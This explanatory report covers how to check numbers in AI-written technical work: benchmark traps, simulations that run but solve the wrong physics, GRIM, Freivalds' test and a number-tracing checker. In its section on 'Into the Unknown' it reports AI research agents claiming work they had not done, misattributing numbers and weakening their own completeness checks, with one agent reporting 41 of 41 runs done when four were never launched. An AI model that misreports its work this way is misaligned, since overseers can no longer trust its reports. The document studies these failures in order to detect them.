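The two strongest models in the table solved about 96% of the traps. For these two, the table doesn't support Ran and colleagues' conclusion that even leading models "remain weak" when conditions rule out a familiar method. However, the traps favour strong models, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of them and the set included only traps that a leading model could solve. The 3% figure is therefore probably too low.

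Strong models also fell for some traps. Models solved only 42% of the hardest kind, problems that lie outside the range where an approximation works. In one, the solver must find how fast two balls must move towards each other for the Earth's rotation to make them just miss. The usual approximation assumes that the balls barely curve before they meet, but these balls are too large relative to their starting distance for that to hold. Seven of the nine configurations gave the predicted wrong answer in at least one run.

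Larger drops appear in *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026), which changes programming problems so that the original solution must fail. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) had earlier made similar changes to mathematics problems. On AlgoBench, average accuracy fell from 85.1% to 53.6% for five older models, and by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of 400 failed programs by GPT-4o, 42.3% reused the old solution and only 9.0% had ordinary programming bugs. Many of the changed problems also need a more advanced algorithm, so reuse of old solutions explains only part of the drop.

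### Correct execution and correct method

Running a program shows whether it executes correctly, but not whether its method is correct, because a computer can carry out instructions that don't answer the question.

Another AtmosCoder-Bench problem asks how fast air rises inside a storm when it flows in from the sides at 3 m/s. The storm is a cylinder with a radius of 500 km, and the inflow is 1 km deep. Air enters through the side, with area 2πRh, and leaves through the top, with area πR². The upward speed is therefore

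w = 2 × 3 × 1,000 / 500,000 = 0.012 m/s

Eleven of the 16 configurations left out the factor of two in at least one run and got 0.006 m/s, although their programs ran without errors.

A model can write a correct comment in its code and still get the calculation wrong. In one trap, GPT-5.5 correctly labelled a heat flux as an average over a layer of air, but then used it in a formula that needs the surface value. The program returned 2.80 m/s instead of 3.53 m/s.

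The 5% tolerance can also accept an answer reached by a wrong method. On a problem about water vapour, 21 of 48 attempts dropped a term from the formula and got an answer 5.5% too low. Those attempts failed, but they would have passed if the same mistake had produced a slightly smaller error.

The gap between running and being right is wider in engineering simulations. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, asked models to set up 220 simulations in MOOSE, a widely used program for solving physical equations. Of the setups that ran, 41–60% differed from an expert's version in at least one way, such as a missing term or a wrong boundary condition. The figure was 68% for the newer GPT-6 Sol, though the researchers had turned its reasoning off. These differences usually changed the results. In a smaller set of cases, 56 of 63 faulty setups gave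 results more than 1% away from the expert's, compared with 6 of the 48 setups that passed every check.

A MOOSE setup lists the terms of its equations, so software can compare them with the intended terms without running the simulation. The researchers' checker caught 1,286 of 1,313 deliberate changes to the physics and accepted all 962 harmless rewrites. But it needs a correct statement of the intended equations. When a model wrote that statement from its interpretation of the request, the checker could carry errors in that interpretation into the code.

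Letting a model test its own program doesn't close the gap either. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts at engineering calculations to find out why models submit wrong code that has passed their own checks. Even when models could run and revise their code, no system solved more than 78.8% of the tasks on all three attempts.

### Limits of the design

Ran and colleagues limited AtmosCoder-Bench to problems with a single checkable answer, removing open-ended problems and those with several defensible answers. Many real problems in the field are of the kinds they removed. An engineer often has to decide which data to trust or which approximation is good enough, and a score of 97.6% is weak evidence that a model can make those decisions well.

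Some of the reference answers are based on agreement among three models, which can all make the same mistake. One problem asks how much the Earth's rotation weakens gravity at the equator. The right answer is 0.69%, but 27 of 48 attempts gave exactly half of that and only 8 were right, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong value. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. The experts' recalculation protects against this, and most of the references also match a printed answer.

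Wrong references can also make models look worse than they are. Hu and colleagues checked SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, and found 192 faults that caused it to reject correct solutions. Some reference answers were wrong, and some questions left out a convention that the marking required. After they fixed the faults, the accuracy of 12 models on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. Spotting most of the faults took specialist knowledge, so running the code would not have exposed them.

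## How can the numbers in a finished report be checked?

The possible checks depend on what the reader has. With only the text, a reader can redo calculations and rule out impossible figures. With the code and result files, a reader can also find out whether a number came from the experiment that the report names. Each check leaves something unproved:

| What the reader has | Check | What it leaves unproved |
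|---|---|---|
| Only the text | Units, rough size, recalculation, GRIM test | Whether the inputs are true |
| A proposed solution | Substitution, Freivalds' test | Whether the equation fits the problem |
| A formal proof | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement matches the report |
| Code and data | Rerunning | Whether the report describes the code that ran |
| Result files | Tracing each number to an entry | Whether the experiment was sound |
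| A database of source values | Proof-Carrying Numbers | Whether the source and the surrounding sentence are right |

### With only the text

The quickest check is to follow the units. In the heater calculation, kg × kJ/(kg·°C) × °C leaves kJ, and dividing by 3,600 kJ per kWh leaves kWh. This would catch an answer that gave 37,710 kWh instead of 37,710 kJ, but an answer of 7.8 kWh would pass because it has the right unit.

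A rough estimate catches figures that are far too large or too small. Rounding the inputs gives 200 × 4 × 50 = 40,000 kJ, and dividing by about 4,000 gives 10 kWh. A figure of 37,710 kWh is absurd, since a 3 kW heater would need 17 months to supply it. The wrong answer of 7.8 kWh is harder to rule out, because rounding could explain its difference from 10 kWh.

Recalculating the step shows whether the energy figure is right, since 200 × 4.19 × 45 / 3,600 gives 10.475 kWh. The choice of step matters, because someone who checked only the heating time would find nothing wrong. Recalculation doesn't test the inputs, however. If the tank holds 250 litres, a correct calculation for 200 litres still gives the wrong energy.

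A reader can redo a calculation only if the report gives the inputs and the method, and LLM judges disagree about whether a report does so. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two LLM judges assess Chinese financial reports by ten AI agents. One of the ten rules on sound argument was that readers should be able to check the key calculations. The judges applied it to 9,196 cases, each covering one analytical question in one report. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash flagged a problem in 3,030 cases and GPT-6 Luna in 1,194, and both flagged the same 898. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the highest for any of the ten rules.

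DeepSeek also flagged 75% of the cases that GPT-6 Luna flagged, so the two models seem to differ mainly in strictness. They agreed much better (0.71) on specific questions, such as whether a report names a firm's competitors. So evaluators would probably get more consistent verdicts by asking whether a report states each input, unit and formula.

The GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") can detect reported averages that no set of whole-number answers, such as ratings from 1 to 5, could produce. Suppose a report gives a mean of 3.47 from 20 answers. The answers would have to add up to 20 × 3.47 = 69.4, but whole numbers always add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 answers can produce 3.47.

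With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so the test would catch about 80% of means with random endings. The test becomes weaker as the sample grows, and for means with two decimals it works only on samples below 100, as *Statistical heartburn* explains in an analysis of four articles about pizza. Averaging several questions per person weakens it in the same way, because 20 people who each answer five questions give 100 answers in total.

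In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 psychology articles. Only 71 reported suitable data, and 36 of these appeared to contain at least one impossible mean. A misprint or an unreported missing answer can cause such an error. Crone and Green (2025) warn in *Tools of the data detective* that an anomaly alone isn't enough to establish misconduct. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a mean is right, since a made-up mean of 3.45 passes.

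A tool called statcheck looks for inconsistent p-values by recalculating them from the test statistics printed beside them. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, validation studies found that it detects more than 83% of errors and passes more than 96% of error-free results.

### With a proposed result

One way to check a result is to work backwards from it, which can take much less work than producing it. For example, a report might state that heating 200 kg of water from 15 °C to 60 °C takes 7.8 kWh. That is 28,080 kJ, and warming this much water by one degree takes 838 kJ, so 7.8 kWh would warm it by only 33.5 degrees, to 48.5 °C.

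The saving is larger for problems that require a search. In Halstead and Westover's factoring test, finding a factor takes more than 1,800 divisions, but one multiplication would confirm a proposed pair of factors. Multiplication can't check a model's claim that the number has no factors. Substitution also doesn't show that a solution is the only one. Both 2 and 3 satisfy x² − 5x + 6 = 0, so a report that gives only x = 2 would pass.

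Freivalds' test applies the same idea to matrix multiplication, which is common in engineering and machine learning. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose a report claims that AB = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Multiplying A by B with the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. The test takes about 3n² per round:

1. Choose a random column r of n entries, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.
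2. Calculate Br, then A(Br), then Cr.
3. Reject the claim if A(Br) and Cr differ.

A correct C always passes. A wrong C passes a single round at most half the time, so for k independent rounds

P(a wrong C passes every round) ≤ 1/2ᵏ

To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, some entry d of D isn't zero. Changing the matching entry of r from 0 to 1 changes one entry of Dr by d, so at most one of the two choices can make that entry zero and hide the error.

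For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If a report gives 51 instead of 50, checking with the column (0, 1) or (1, 1) reveals the error, but checking with (0, 0) or (1, 0) does not.

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds of the test take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to recompute the product by the standard method. A wrong product then passes less than once in a million tries, assuming exact arithmetic. With rounded decimals, the reader has to allow a small difference, which can hide a small error. The test also can't show that A and B were the right matrices to multiply.

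### With a formal proof

A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. It gives very strong assurance, but only about the formal statement. It could confirm that 200 × 4.19 × 45 / 3,600 is exactly 10.475, but not that the tank holds 200 litres or that 4.19 is the heat capacity of water.

Someone also has to compare the formal statement with the report. If the report makes a claim about all whole numbers but the proof covers only even ones, the proof checker will accept the proof, and the claim may still be false. Most numbers in technical reports come from measurements or simulations, so the checker often has nothing to verify.

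### With the code

Rerunning the code shows whether it still produces the same number. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, points out that this confirms only the recorded setup. The report may still describe a different setup, or name different data from what the code used to calculate the score. Experiment-tracking software can record the settings, but someone still has to compare them with the text.

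Rerunning also repeats any mistake in the code, such as the wrong methods in many AtmosCoder-Bench programs that ran without errors.

### Why 114 of 135 papers failed an integrity check

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can write honest and complete research papers. Ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own published or recent work. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, with the original paper, its code and data, and no time limit. Each agent had to submit a paper with its code and logs.

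An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times against requirements that the scientists had reviewed. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the integrity check, and none met all the requirements for integrity, completeness and scientific success. The best-scoring agent, which used the same model as the judge, wrote 11 of the 21. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four.

Some papers failed in more than one way. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Only two presented typed-in results as calculated ones.

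The check had about 18 requirements per paper on average, and a paper failed if it missed any one of them. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten runs when there had been nine. If meeting 90% of the requirements had been enough, 31 papers would have passed. Lee and colleagues call the 114 failing papers "not honest", but the verdicts don't show intent, and some of the faults could be careless mistakes.

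The agents' own checks were often too weak to catch such faults. Lee and colleagues examined the working records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of its launch script. It then based its completeness check on that script instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

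Readers can respond better to a failed check if they know what went wrong with the numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions by hand. They looked for each number in the agent's result files and checked whether the entry described the same experiment, quantity and model as the paper.

Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors, not results. Among the other 211, 158 were traceable to the right result, 47 matched only an entry for something else, and six had no supporting entry. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers, or about four in five, exist in the files but belong to something else. These are some of their examples:

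| What the paper reports | Where the value occurs in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline method |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| An overhead factor of 1.57 | A line saying that a step took 1.57 seconds |

A simple search for each value can't detect these errors, because the value is there. In the two samples, such a search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

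The same weakness makes the four-in-five figure less certain. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of numbers, about 87% of the altered values still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore often match an unrelated entry too, and the annotators would label it as coming from the wrong source. The 1.57 seconds example may be such a coincidence. Four in five is better treated as an upper estimate of the share of unsupported numbers that are misattributed rather than invented. The six numbers with no entry weren't necessarily invented either, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

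### Matching, context and decoys

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses no language model and works in three stages.

**Matching.** The checker looks for entries in the result files that round to the number in the paper. For a number v with d decimal places, an entry u matches if

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages, it also tries 100 × u, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. It ignores code and text written for people, because a number can appear in the agent's notes without having come from an experiment.

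**Context score.** The checker then compares the words around the number in the paper (the set C) with the labels attached to the entry (the set E):

score = (words in both C and E) / (√(words in C or E) × √(words in C))

Suppose C has six words, E has four, and three appear in both. Together they contain seven different words, so the score is 3 / (√7 × √6) = 0.46. The best-scoring entry must reach 0.12.

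A wrong number can score well by chance if the files contain many similar results. The checker therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker certifies the reported value only if it scores higher than every decoy.

One paper in the study reports that an entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. The files contain an entry of 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". This entry scores 0.38, and no decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the number. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000, which matches 24 entries. The highest-scoring one is a configuration setting at 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker doesn't certify the number. The annotators also judged that it came from the wrong source.

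The table shows what each stage adds for the 211 results. The last column gives the share of deliberately wrong values that the method accepts.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Wrong values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching alone | 208 | 158 | 87.4% |
| Matching and context score | 103 | 95 | 18.9% |
| All three stages | 85 | 78 | 1.3% |

The context score provides most of the protection against misattribution. The decoys don't improve accuracy on the labelled numbers, but they would help if an agent invented a value that happened to match a plausible entry.

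### What certification means

Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Certification is therefore good evidence that a number came from the right result, but the checker certifies only 23% of numbers.

A missing certificate is little evidence of an error, because 80 of the 126 uncertified numbers were also traceable. Many had scored just below the threshold, often because one sentence reported several numbers, or had scored lower than an unrelated log entry.

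The certified share was 76% for GPT-6 Astra, 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 8% and 17% for the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this to how traceable the agents' numbers are. That can't be the whole explanation, because the checker finds only about a third of traceable numbers on average. At that rate, it couldn't certify 76% of an agent's numbers even if all of them were traceable. It must work much better on GPT-6 Astra's files, perhaps because their labels are clearer. The 76% also comes from only four papers.

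Even a correctly traced number can come from a bad experiment or support the wrong conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results, partly because the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

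### The checker and a language model

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions and file entries as the human annotators and asked it to label each number. The table compares the methods on 129 results that the researchers had not used for tuning. Of these, 94 were traceable.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Matching alone | 127 | 94 |
| Checker | 57 | 51 |
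| Language model | 102 | 91 |
| Both checker and language model | 52 | 51 |

The language model accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, while the checker accepted just over half. About 89% of the numbers each method accepted were traceable. Across all 211 results, the model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers and the checker accepted seven. The model also accepted about twice as many numbers overall, so its extra errors don't mean its approval is much less reliable than the checker's.

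The two methods work best together. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable. People can then concentrate on the remaining numbers, starting with those that the language model rejected. The language model still needs something like the checker, which selected the file entries given to the model.

### A second judge

The number of papers that pass the integrity check depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers with the same instructions and requirements, but in different software. Claude passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The judges agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one.

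Each judge usually gave the same verdicts when it graded a paper again, so random variation doesn't explain most of the gap. Both judges also found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's models, more in papers by Anthropic's, and the most in papers by open-weight models. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's models came first only because an OpenAI model was the judge.

Claude was more lenient than the other judge, especially toward Anthropic's models, but the larger gap for those models could be due to chance in such a small sample. Nobody settled the disagreements by hand, so the comparison doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

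A judge can also miss problems outside a paper's main results. Claude Opus 5.5's papers met about 93% of GPT-6 Astra's integrity requirements, yet the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. Only two or three of the judge's requirements per paper were about tracing numbers, so it may have checked mainly the headline figures. The checker misses many traceable numbers, so confirming this would require labeling more of these papers by hand.

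### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Software can also link numbers to their sources while a model writes the report. Solatorio (2025) proposes such a system in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*. The model attaches a source identifier to each number, and a separate program compares the number with the source value before the reader sees the text. The program adds a "verified" mark only if the two match, and a warning if they don't. A number without an identifier gets no mark. The model can't fake the mark by writing "verified" or a tick, because the mark comes from the program that displays the text.

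Whoever runs the system decides what counts as a match. The rule can require exact equality, or it can allow rounding, different ways of writing a value (such as "K" for thousand), or a stated tolerance for numbers given with a word such as "about". In Solatorio's example, a database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. The reader sees a warning under the exact rule, but a rule that allowed rounding to two decimals would accept the number.

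As written, the rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, so rounding to whole numbers would wrongly match a displayed value of 6.4% with a source value of 5.7%. Rounding only the source value would avoid this error.

Proof-Carrying Numbers also doesn't check the sentence around a number. If a model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% and attached the identifier for the Philippines, the number would still get its mark. A reader could notice the mismatch by opening the source details, but the automatic check wouldn't detect it. The system therefore keeps miscopied values from getting a mark, but it doesn't fully prevent misattribution and can't show that the source is right.

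Solatorio proves that the program marks a number only when the number satisfies the chosen rule, but doesn't measure how often models attach the right identifiers. The system also doesn't yet cover figures that a model calculates from several source values, such as ratios and totals. The energy in the heater answer is one of these, so it could carry a mark only if the software ran the calculation and stored the result, 10.475 kWh, as a source value. If the model then attached that value's identifier to 7.8 kWh, the reader would see a warning.
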